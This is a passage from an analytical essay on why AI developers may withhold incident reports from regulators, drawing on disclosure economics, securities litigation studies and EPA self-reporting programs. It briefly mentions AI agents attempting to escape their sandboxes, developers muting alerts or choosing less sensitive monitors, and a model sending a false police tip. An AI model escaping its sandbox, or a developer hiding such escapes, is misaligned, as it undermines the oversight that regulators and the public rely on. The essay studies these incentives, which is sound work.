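In a simple example, ten developers each have one incident, ranked in severity from 1 to 10. Everyone knows that each developer has an incident, but the regulator doesn't know how severe each one is. If all stay silent, the regulator treats each incident as average, at 5.5. The five developers with incidents from 1 to 5 would do better by proving their severity, so they disclose. The regulator then knows that the remaining incidents average 8, so the developers at 6 and 7 disclose as well. This process, which economists call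 unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst incident is silent, and the regulator can infer how severe that incident is.

Whether it pays to tell a regulator the truth depends on everyone knowing that a silent company has something to disclose. Dye showed in 1985 that a company can stay silent if others think it might not have the information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, used the same idea in a model of manufacturers, where firms with bad test results can stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of firms that never ran the test.

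Suppose, for example, that severity again runs from 0 to 1, and that three quarters of developers know how severe their own incident is. The rest don't know and can't prove that they don't. Developers who know their incident is milder than two thirds disclose it, and those with worse incidents stay silent. The silent group then contains equal numbers of developers who don't know, whose incidents average one half, and developers who are concealing, whose incidents average five sixths. The average for the whole group is two thirds, so a developer with a worse incident gains nothing by disclosing it. The worst third of known incidents therefore stays hidden. Even if 96% of developers knew how severe their incident was, the worst sixth of known incidents would stay hidden.

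An AI developer can plausibly claim that it didn't know about an incident. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A regulator who hears nothing from a developer cannot easily tell whether there was no incident, the developer missed one, or the developer is hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a firm that really lacks information would like to prove it, but that a private auditor cannot certify this. The state is better placed to do so because it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. The EU's Code helps modestly by making signatories record which required facts they lack. Once a developer has written "we have lost six hours of logs", it can no longer benefit from leaving the matter vague.

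### The advantage of not knowing

If reporting bad news hurts a company and ignorance is a good excuse, the company can avoid trouble by not looking for problems. In Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 model, testing is free, but a seller required by law to publish any test results may still decline to test, because buyers then have no reason to take missing results as a sign of a bad product.

Polinsky and Shavell added the cost of testing and compared a duty to disclose with voluntary disclosure. Under the voluntary rule, information is worth more to a firm because the firm can suppress a bad result, and because customers suspect a firm that has not tested of suppressing one. More firms therefore test. A duty to disclose makes firms that have tested reveal more, but fewer firms test. Either rule can be the better one for society.

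Their result supports voluntary safety reporting less than it may seem. In their model, the extra testing helps customers only when the results are good, because firms still hide bad ones. An agency that collects incident reports mostly wants the bad news. They also note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, a duty to disclose would clearly be better than voluntary disclosure. In practice, the government controls only some testing. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

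The same problem is more acute when companies monitor for misconduct. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes could discourage them from looking for those crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. If a company does not monitor its employees, they commit five offenses, and the authorities detect each with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, they commit three offenses, but the probability of detection rises to one in two because prosecutors can obtain what the monitors find. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring.

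So this company will not monitor, however large the fine. A larger fine makes the problem worse because monitoring would then add even more to the fines the company expects to pay. When monitoring prevents more offenses than it exposes, the company will do some of it, though still too little.

Prosecutors can use a company's own records against it. Arlen and Kraakman cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, where the government gathered evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

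The same calculation applies to AI agents, though they are not employees. An alarm that goes off whenever an agent leaves its sandbox will stop some escapes and create a dated record of the rest. Under a rule that punishes every recorded escape, a developer might do better with a less sensitive alarm. Researchers who later counted the developer's reports would find very few, and might wrongly attribute this to good engineering.

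Arlen and Kraakman propose making part of the penalty depend on whether the company did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. In their example, a company that monitors properly owes no fine and pays only for the monitoring, so a fine of twice that cost is enough to persuade it to monitor. They would keep the rest of the penalty, because a company that never pays for harm has too little reason to prevent it. The scheme's weakness is that a court must decide what counts as proper monitoring. That is hard for a brokerage and harder for AI agents, whose developers are still working out how to monitor them.

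### When the government cannot promise restraint

The reporting inequality treats the penalties for reporting and for silence as fixed in advance. But a government can change how it treats a company after reading its report. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes how this worked in planned economies, where planners used a factory's output to set its next target. A manager who did well one year therefore faced a harder target the next.

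*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes what happens when a planner cannot commit to future terms. In its two-period model, a factory may be more or less productive, and only its manager knows which. If the manager of a productive factory reveals this in the first period, the planner sets second-period terms that take all the factory's surplus. The manager weighs what the factory would lose now by pretending to be unproductive against what the planner would take later. Depending on the balance, managers of productive factories always hide their productivity, always reveal it, or hide it some of the time.

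An AI developer might hide a dangerous capability or a weakness in its safeguards. Suppose that hiding the finding would cost it $1 million this year, and that the government, once informed, could impose terms costing $3 million next year. The developer will reveal the finding only if it thinks the chance of those terms is below one in three. That chance depends on what officials or their successors will want once they have the information, not on whether officials mean well today.

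The planner in the model would always do at least as well if it could bind itself. Freixas and colleagues suggest that it usually does not because it can rewrite the terms at any time, a new planner may not honor the old one's promises, and long-term plans are hard to draw up when new information keeps arriving. These reasons all apply to AI policy. A White House recommendation of leniency does not bind the next administration, or even the same one a year later. A use restriction in a statute is harder to undo, though Congress or a state legislature can still repeal it.

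A government may be able to encourage honesty even if nobody believes its promises. In the model, the planner may offer more generous terms in the first period than it otherwise would, so that honesty is rewarded immediately. Similarly, when a developer reports an incident, an agency could promptly provide technical help or warn the developer about attacks on its rivals.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) describes a parallel problem inside companies. A board of directors both advises the chief executive and monitors him. It gives better advice if he tells it more, but the same information helps it overrule him. A chief executive who faces a tough, independent board may therefore tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one.

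Safety agencies have the same two jobs as boards, but the comparison has limits. Directors and executives both want the company to prosper, whereas an agency has to protect people who may gain nothing from the company's success. A friendly agency might hear more but do too little about it. A chief executive also gets advice in return for candor, but a developer whose engineers understand its models better than anyone in government may expect little useful advice from an agency, which leaves only the risk of being candid.

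### What to look for in the data

If the reporting inequality describes real companies, they should report most readily what outsiders are likely to discover anyway, and inspections should lead to more reports. Companies that fear leverage should file fewer reports about incidents that only insiders know about. A count of reports will miss this shortfall if most of them concern events that were already public.

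Heavier penalties for not reporting should increase the number of reports without improving their content, because some companies that would have stayed silent will file minimal reports instead. They may also lead companies to over-report defensively, a common complaint about the reports that banks file with their regulators. Reports should become more complete only if companies face penalties for omissions or the government has less leverage over them.

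Arlen and Kraakman's example suggests the opposite effect. If companies respond to heavier penalties by looking for incidents less, they should know about fewer incidents and report fewer. The two opposing effects may cancel out, leaving the number of reports unchanged, as if the penalties had no effect. To separate them, a researcher needs evidence of how hard companies look, such as their spending on monitoring, or a list of incidents that outsiders found independently.

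The theories also disagree about serious incidents. In Sobel and Crawford's example, when a developer wants a weaker response than its regulator does, it describes severe incidents most precisely and mild ones most vaguely. In Dye's model, it withholds the severe incidents. Both patterns could appear in the same files if the first applies to judgments and the second to checkable facts. Cases where an outsider proves that the company knew about an incident would test this. Dye's model predicts that the company will then quickly disclose the facts others can verify, because it can no longer claim ignorance, but its account of how worried it was may stay as vague as before.

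Predictions also conflict about how a long relationship with a regulator affects candor. In the ratchet model, a company hides information because it will deal with the same government again. It should be more candid when it expects no further dealings, and less candid after officials have used a rival's report against that rival. But repeated dealings also let an agency build a reputation for restraint. If reputation matters more, companies should report more fully to a long-established regulator with a record of leniency than to a new one, even when both have the same legal powers.

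## What does securities disclosure show?

For decades, publicly traded American companies have had to write for readers who may use their words against them, and researchers can read nearly everything they file. The companies must publish annual and quarterly reports, and a short notice called an 8-K when certain important events occur. They may also volunteer information, most often earnings forecasts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, reviews the filings and can fine companies or sue them and their executives.

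Shareholders can sue as well. In a class action, investors who lost money accuse the company of misleading them. They must prove, among other things, that it knowingly or recklessly misstated or left out something important. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue the managers on the company's behalf over any kind of misconduct.

Most studies measure fear of shareholders, so they are limited evidence about fear of the state. A shareholder cannot cancel a government contract or refuse an export license. Shareholders also tend to sue after bad news becomes public and the share price falls, whereas an agency may be the only outsider that knows what a confidential report contains.

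### Does the threat of lawsuits bring out bad news?

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that fear of lawsuits leads firms to disclose bad news early. He studied 93 Nasdaq companies in the 1980s. According to Billings, 25% of firms facing large, negative earnings news warned investors early, while only 6% of those facing large, positive news announced it early. The good news usually came as a number or a range for the year's earnings, but the warnings tended to be general statements about the current quarter. Fear of lawsuits may therefore have led firms to disclose bad news earlier but more vaguely. However, Skinner did not observe a change in that fear, and managers may also have been protecting their reputations.

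Warning investors early does not reliably prevent lawsuits. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that companies volunteered information more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in others, because managers disclosed more as the news got worse. After allowing for the size of shareholders' losses, he found some evidence that earlier disclosure was associated with smaller settlements. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports that, among sued companies, those that had said more in press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in court. This does not prove that disclosure hurt them, since companies with worse news may both say more and have weaker defenses.

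Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, companies were less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. Their forecasts covered shorter periods, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges, but were as accurate as before, so managers had apparently become more guarded rather than worse at forecasting. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior'*, pointed out that managers of sued firms see plaintiffs use their earlier statements to try to prove wrongdoing.

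Researchers later studied 654 lawsuits from 2001 to 2015, separating good news from bad, and also found fewer forecasts overall. But warnings of bad news came earlier and more often, so the companies had mainly cut forecasts of good or neutral news. A safety agency would miss those forecasts much less than an investor would.

### Two natural experiments with opposite results

A company that shareholders have just sued has often had a terrible year, which could itself change what the company says. Two later groups of researchers therefore studied legal changes that made it harder for shareholders of some companies, but not others, to sue.

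Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board before filing any derivative suit. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members are often defendants, and filings fell by about a third. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, compared companies incorporated in these states with companies incorporated elsewhere. Once lawsuits became harder to file, the affected companies issued about 29% more earnings forecasts. The average company had issued less than one a year, so the increase was roughly one extra forecast every four years. Voluntary 8-K notices rose by about 8%, and managers' discussion of results in the annual report grew by about 7%.

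Forecasts of both good and bad news increased, and they became more precise. Disclosure had not begun to rise before the laws passed, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the increase. However, the figure for forecasts is based on only the last five states to adopt the laws, because the data start in 1998.

The other experiment began in 1999, when the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states unexpectedly made class actions harder to bring. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere and followed them for four years on either side of the ruling. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) reports that the western companies became about 6% less likely to issue any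 forecast in a given year. The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years after it the western companies averaged 2.5 a year, against 3.5 elsewhere.

The technology crash of 2000 hit California hard and might explain some of this, but it would not easily explain the whole pattern. Western companies began forecasting more again when the Supreme Court imposed a more uniform standard in 2007. Companies in Nevada also became less likely to forecast after a 2001 state law reduced their risk of lawsuits.

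So companies said more after derivative suits became harder and less after class actions became harder. Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, explain the difference by what each kind of suit punishes. Class actions punish bad disclosure, so a weaker threat gives companies less reason to disclose. Derivative suits punish a much wider range of misconduct, so a weaker threat also changes how managers run the company, and they may then have different things to report. After the state laws passed, some investors had a greater information advantage over others, even though companies were disclosing more often. *Does shareholder litigation affect the corporate information environment?* finds that share prices revealed less about individual firms, and likewise attributes this to changes in how firms invested, not to withholding. The extra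 forecasts that Bourveau and colleagues counted may therefore not be ones that companies had previously withheld out of fear.

The type of news matters too. In *The Effect of Managerial Litigation Risk on Earnings Warnings*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) used the same state laws but looked only at companies facing large earnings shortfalls. Managers became less likely to warn investors when they had less to fear from lawsuits. Houston and colleagues' results also came mainly from forecasts of bad news. Bourveau and colleagues found an increase in bad-news forecasts, which does not fit this pattern, but on balance the evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies reveal bad earnings news sooner.

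AI developers may respond to legal threats differently from the companies in the earnings studies, because earnings come out every quarter. A manager who hides a bad quarter in March will usually have to reveal it in April. In Kaplow and Shavell's reporting inequality, the chance of detection is then close to one, so silence gains the company only a few weeks. In the invented case, no scheduled report would ever require the developer to reveal the agent's failed January escape attempt. The earnings studies are therefore a better guide to incidents that outsiders are likely to discover than to near misses that only employees know about.

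### Longer warnings, not always clearer ones

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to publish "risk factors", a list of the main things that could go wrong. Many already did so because a safe harbor that Congress created in 1995 protects a company from liability for a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful" warnings accompanied it. Congress specified that boilerplate, meaning stock phrases that could apply to any company, would not qualify.

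Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 181 companies with a high risk of class actions and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. The median high-risk company's risk-factor section grew from 265 words to 6,602. The median low-risk company never wrote more than 600 words while the section was voluntary. It wrote far more once the section became compulsory, though typically still less than half as much as a high-risk company. So fear of lawsuits led high-risk companies to write long warnings, but low-risk companies wrote them only when the law required it.

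They also measured copying as the share of three-word sequences in two successive years' texts that appeared in both. The median was 61% for high-risk companies and 77% for low-risk ones, compared with 1% for texts by different companies. Low-risk companies rewrote their risk factors heavily in 2005, when the duty began, but soon went back to copying as much as before. Large AI developers will also be tempted to copy in California, where they must regularly summarize the risks of using their own models.

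Before 2005, high-risk companies' warnings helped investors predict the volatility of their shares significantly better than low-risk companies' warnings did. Afterwards the difference was not statistically significant. Nelson and Pritchard think the low-risk companies caught up, and those companies' warnings did become easier to read. In a 2007 draft, Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies add cautionary language when their risk of lawsuits rises but do not remove it when the risk falls. If AI developers behave similarly, guarded language adopted under one administration could outlast the threat that prompted it.

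The safe harbor encouraged some companies to say more. Researchers at HKUST, a Hong Kong university, studied companies that published risk factors only once they had to (HKUST, 2022). After they began doing so, these companies made more forward-looking statements because their managers saw less risk of a lawsuit.

Congress and the SEC both asked for specific warnings, but judges and SEC staff may reward generic ones. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. Judges were less likely to reject longer, less specific warnings. One judge observed approvingly that a company's risk factors ran to more than eight pages, and another accepted wording because it was nearly identical to wording an appeals court had already approved.

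The same researchers also studied how the SEC responds to risk disclosures. Few other studies cited here measure a government agency's response. Among 33,725 annual filings, companies whose risk factors resembled those of others in their industry were less likely to receive an SEC letter criticizing that section. This may be because staff who read many filings from one industry notice the unusual ones. In a sample of 200 letters, the SEC asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one 7 times. These are correlations, and a letter is a much milder consequence than a fine. Still, a lawyer who read these findings would advise a company to write a long risk section that resembles its competitors'.

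Evidence on clarity is mixed. Nelson and Pritchard found that high-risk companies wrote more readable risk factors. But Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that western companies' filings became more readable after the 1999 ruling reduced their risk of lawsuits. Their evidence is stronger because it follows a change in the law, whereas Nelson and Pritchard compared two different kinds of company. Houston and colleagues found that companies issued fewer forecasts after the same ruling. The two studies of the ruling suggest that the threat of lawsuits led companies to issue more forecasts but write less clearly, though forecasts and annual reports are different documents.

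Companies can also respond to legal risk by changing which topics they discuss. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) examines what companies said about the environment on conference calls after another company in their industry was sued over its environmental disclosures. The companies talked relatively less about their past record, which outsiders can increasingly check, and more about the future, including targets decades away. The study found no sign that emissions had changed. There were only seven lawsuits to study, but the pattern persisted in a broader sample. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a report that describes planned safeguards but omits an alert the developer had muted.

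Companies can also soften bad news by choosing when to release it. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, studied more than 1,600 companies that corrected their published accounts between 2003 and 2009. Some managers released the correction together with other announcements, which makes it harder for plaintiffs to prove which news caused their losses.

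### What hacked companies tell investors

Cyberattacks are the closest parallel to AI incidents in securities disclosure, because a company may know about a break-in that outsiders cannot see. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

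Dye's model predicts this pattern. But part of the larger fall may have been punishment for the concealment itself, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference in severity. The study also cannot include attacks that nobody discovered. And the managers may have feared investors and customers more than they feared any government.

In July 2023 the SEC made disclosure harder to avoid by adopting the four-day rule for material cyber incidents. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and its 8-K must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company does not have to state the cause. If the invented break-in had been material, a listed developer could have complied without mentioning the proxy, the muted alert or the January attempt.

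Many early filings revealed little about an incident's consequences. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had entered its email system, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to materially affect its finances. Many companies used the new form for incidents they did not consider material, so in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those under a different heading. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of filings and counted 60% more disclosed incidents than before the rule, but fewer than one filing in ten described a material impact.

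That is roughly what the theory of minimal reports predicts. The comparison has no control group, though, and attacks may have become more common anyway. Four days is also very little time to learn what an attack will cost.

The SEC has punished companies for saying too little. In October 2024 it fined four technology companies over their descriptions of break-ins connected to a Russian espionage campaign. Unisys paid $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already taken gigabytes of its data. Avaya paid $1 million for telling investors that hackers had reached a "limited number" of emails, when it knew that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. The invented lawyer's phrase "limited unintended network activity" is similar wording.

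The fines were small for companies of this size, and Avaya's equaled California's maximum for a single violation by an AI developer. But the SEC imposed them for omissions, and the reporting model suggests that a penalty makes reports fuller only if it applies to omissions. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented. They thought the omitted details would not have mattered to investors, and warned that companies would start filling their risk disclosures with trivial incidents to avoid being second-guessed.

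In May 2025 five banking associations raised a different objection when they asked the SEC to repeal the 8-K requirement. They argued, among other things, that public disclosure could discourage candid communication inside companies and routine sharing of information with others. The associations represent companies that would rather not have the duty, and their petition is better evidence of banks' stated fears than of any change in what banks write down.

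### The SolarWinds case

The espionage campaign had spread through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps organizations manage their computer networks. Hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. SolarWinds announced the attack in an 8-K in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors before and after the attack.

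Much of the SEC's evidence came from the company's own staff. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer wrote that the remote access setup was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything undetected until it was too late. A safety program needs engineers to write such warnings. Security executives and former officials warned the court that using these documents as evidence would discourage employees from writing them, and many companies already have lawyers direct their breach investigations.

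In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. The SEC had argued that the 8-K was misleading because it said the flaw could "potentially" let attackers into customers' systems, when SolarWinds already knew that hackers had attacked some customers. The judge held that the 8-K, written within days of the discovery, conveyed the severity of the attack when read as a whole. He also found the company's general warnings about cyberattacks sufficient. The judge thus accepted a hurried and incomplete first report, which gave companies little reason to write a fuller one.

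The judge let the SEC proceed with one main claim against SolarWinds, about a statement on the company's website that described its security practices as strong. The engineers' documents mattered to that claim because they contradicted the statement. SolarWinds could have reduced this risk by promising less on its website, without changing what its engineers wrote. AI developers in California and New York are in a similar position, because they must publish safety frameworks that an honest incident report could contradict.

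The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid it anything. Shareholders had already obtained a $26 million settlement in a class action. Excluding legal fees, the private suit therefore cost the company far more than the SEC's case did, though Brown spent two years as a defendant in the latter. When it dropped the case, the SEC had a new chairman, and its majority included the two commissioners who had dissented from the 2024 fines. The agency said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. An engineer deciding how frankly to describe a weakness in a memo therefore cannot infer from the outcome how a later commission would use it.

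## What does environmental self-reporting show?

In most of the securities studies, companies had reason to fear shareholders. American environmental law offers a more direct test of fear of the state. A company that admits a violation to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is telling the agency that can inspect it, fine it and refer it to prosecutors. Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has had a policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. Instruments can also measure pollution, so researchers can sometimes check whether a report was true.

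### The price of leniency

The terms are in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy. Under it, a fine has two parts. One recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by installing a filter late. The rest is punishment. The EPA waives all of the punishment if the company meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic compliance program.
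- It found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower exposed the problem, and before the agency was about to find it.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
- It agreed to take steps against a repetition.
- It had no similar violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
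- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach a court order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

A company that misses only the first condition still avoids three quarters of the punishment. The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping its managers uninformed.

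Under these terms, a plant gets no discount for a violation that a legally required emissions monitor detected. If an AI regulator copied the terms and the law required developers to monitor their agents, developers would likewise get no discount for any escape the monitor caught.

The protection also has gaps. The EPA will generally not recommend prosecuting the company, but it may recommend prosecuting individual managers, and the Justice Department makes its own decision in either case. The agency publishes its settlements, so plaintiffs and journalists can read them. It promises not to use a company's audit report to open an investigation, though it may ask for the report once it has other evidence of a violation. The policy is guidance, so the EPA can depart from it in a particular case or revise it without notice.

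### Companies confess after inspectors call

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the policy to disclose violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In the EPA's survey of users, 88% said they would use the policy again, but the survey could not show why other companies had not used it.

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, who study regulation, collected data on the policy's users to find out what made a facility more likely to disclose violations. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarizes the results of that earlier work. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited, if the government had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. For example, the EPA wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations before it and the states increased inspections.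 Facilities were also more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

Both results fit the reporting inequality's prediction and what companies said. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey cited by the EPA, more than 90% of companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. More than half of respondents said they would audit more in return for lower penalties. But inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those may have more violations to report.

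*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not use it and that regulators caught breaking the law. It finds no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. This may be because regulators had caught every company in the comparison group, presumably often through inspections, which would make any effect of inspections hard to detect. Toffel and Short cite another study, by Stretesky and Gabriel, that used a similar comparison but measured how heavily regulators inspected each company's industry and region. Companies under heavier inspection were more likely to disclose violations of the Clean Air Act. On balance, the evidence favors the view that the threat of discovery makes companies more likely to disclose violations.

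The regulator's response to disclosure is at least as relevant to fear of leverage. Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less after they disclosed, especially those with good records, although the EPA had never promised this. The ratchet model would suggest the opposite, with the agency treating a confession as a reason to look harder at the company. An EPA administrator told one of the two researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that took part. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, which studies facilities that handle hazardous waste, likewise finds that inspections fell after disclosure and that facilities facing frequent inspections were the most likely to disclose. It raises the possibility that some did so strategically, confessing to something small to keep inspectors away.

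Whether those facilities deserved the lighter treatment depends on what they did afterwards. Toffel and Short (2007) found that disclosers' compliance with the Clean Air Act improved. Fewer inspections can by themselves reduce the number of recorded violations, so a second measure is useful. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and these also declined on average among facilities that committed to policing themselves. But the improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records. The researchers found no evidence of improvement at facilities with a history of problems, so regulators could learn little from a disclosure alone about whether a bad performer had reformed.

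### Many confessions, mostly about paperwork

Even if these studies are all right about who discloses violations, they may offer little evidence about whether the disclosures were useful. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor. They were more likely to involve a failure to report or keep records than the violations the EPA found, and less likely to involve emissions. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the EPA itself believed by 2008 that many disclosures involved minor paperwork.

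The EPA's later figures fit this pattern. The law firm Goldberg Segalla reports that about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and that the EPA refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than 12 times. The EPA presents the low number of refusals as a sign of success, but it would also be low if companies with dangerous violations kept quiet because they knew they would not qualify.

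Inspections can increase disclosure while most disclosures remain trivial, because the same discount is worth very different amounts for different violations. In a hypothetical example, two plant owners each have a 10% chance of being caught. If they confess, the EPA waives the punishment, but they must still repay what they saved and fix the violation. The first owner saved $2,000 by not filing a form and faces a $50,000 punishment. Silence costs $5,200 on average and confession costs $2,000, so the owner confesses. The second has operated for years without a pollution scrubber, which saved $3 million. This owner faces a $1 million punishment and would have to spend $5 million on the equipment. Confession costs $8 million, while silence costs $900,000 on average. An inspector's visit might double the chance of being caught, but silence would then cost $1.8 million on average, still far less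 than confession.

The missing forms had some value, since many would have told neighbors which toxic chemicals a plant was releasing. But an AI regulator would most want to hear about a finding that could force a developer to delay or withdraw a model, the equivalent of the missing scrubber. Waiving even California's maximum fine would do little to persuade a developer to report a problem that would cost it far more to fix.

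### Ten thousand studies at a fixed price

In one case, companies did hand over large amounts of information about danger to people. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the EPA promptly when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. Around 1990, some companies told the agency they were reluctant to search their files for old studies they should have sent in. They cited the "very high monetary penalties" they would face for reporting late (EPA 1991).

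The EPA responded with a one-time offer. A company that agreed to audit its files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other late study, up to a total of $1 million. In April 1991 the EPA changed the agreement so that companies took no position on whether handing over a study amounted to admitting a violation. More than 120 companies signed up, sent in over 10,000 studies and reports, and paid about $22 million altogether.

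This is some of the best evidence that fear of official penalties suppresses safety information. The companies already had the studies and were already required to report them, and the EPA said it had not changed its interpretation of that requirement. If reporting depended mainly on what the law defines as reportable, a lower penalty should have made little difference.

However, the offer worked partly as a threat, because it was temporary and a company that let it pass would again face full penalties for whatever the EPA later found. The number of studies also overstates how much useful information the agency gained. A company reached the $1 million cap with its 67th study of people or its 167th of any other kind, and further studies added no penalty. A cautious lawyer would then submit anything that might conceivably count, which is defensive over-reporting. An old laboratory study is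 also a finished document that a company can pull from its files, unlike a warning that an engineer was afraid to write down.

The audit did not reveal everything either. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, blood tests showed that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and the company later found the chemical in local drinking water. The EPA received the evidence in 2001 from a lawyer who had obtained internal documents while suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer. In 2004, the agency accused the company of unlawfully withholding the information. DuPont maintained that it had met its legal duties. In 2005, it settled without admitting liability, paying a $10.25 million fine and agreeing to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

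Private lawsuits cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off to hold the Teflon business, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 personal injury claims over PFOA. Nobody outside DuPont can know whether it withheld the 1981 results from the EPA for fear of such claims, but a promise to charge $15,000 for a late study would have mattered very little beside them. The chemical audit removed most of the danger of EPA fines but not of lawsuits, so it probably worked best for studies that were unlikely to lead to one.

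### Keeping audits secret

From 1993 onward, more than 20 American states tried to reduce both dangers. Some passed audit-privilege laws, which let a company withhold its environmental audits from courts and regulators. Some passed immunity laws, which spare a company penalties for violations that it finds, reports and fixes, and many states passed both kinds. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*, Texas's Audit Act, for instance, offers immunity from civil and administrative penalties under state environmental, health and safety rules.

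The two kinds of law reward different behavior. To get immunity, a company usually has to tell the state what it found. A privilege makes it safer to look for problems but gives the company no reason to tell anyone about them. It can also keep people harmed by a violation from learning its cause. The EPA has opposed both, arguing that they weaken enforcement and invite secrecy.

An early survey of facilities by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that state environmental audit laws had no effect on how much companies audited or disclosed. Stoner and Miller (1999) publicized this result in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. Both worked for the EPA, which had campaigned against the laws, but the survey came from an organization that serves the legislatures that had passed them. Toffel and Short's earlier work, by contrast,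 linked immunity to more disclosure. Their finding deserves somewhat more weight because they looked at what facilities did, while a survey depends on what managers remember and choose to say.

Guerrero and Innes examined pollution itself, following industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections, apparently by encouraging companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased both, because companies that expected no penalty had less reason to prevent violations. This supports Arlen and Kraakman's argument for keeping part of the penalty even when a company reports. The study does not show that privilege made companies more candid, since a plant can find and fix a leak without telling the state.

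State protection can also fail in federal court. In 2021 a company sued under the Clean Air Act tried to withhold emissions tests under Texas's privilege. According to *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, the federal judge accepted that the privilege existed under state law but refused to apply it, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition to such privileges. If California or New York made AI incident reports privileged, a federal court might likewise refuse to apply the privilege when a developer faced a federal claim.

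### Does a gentler agency hear more?

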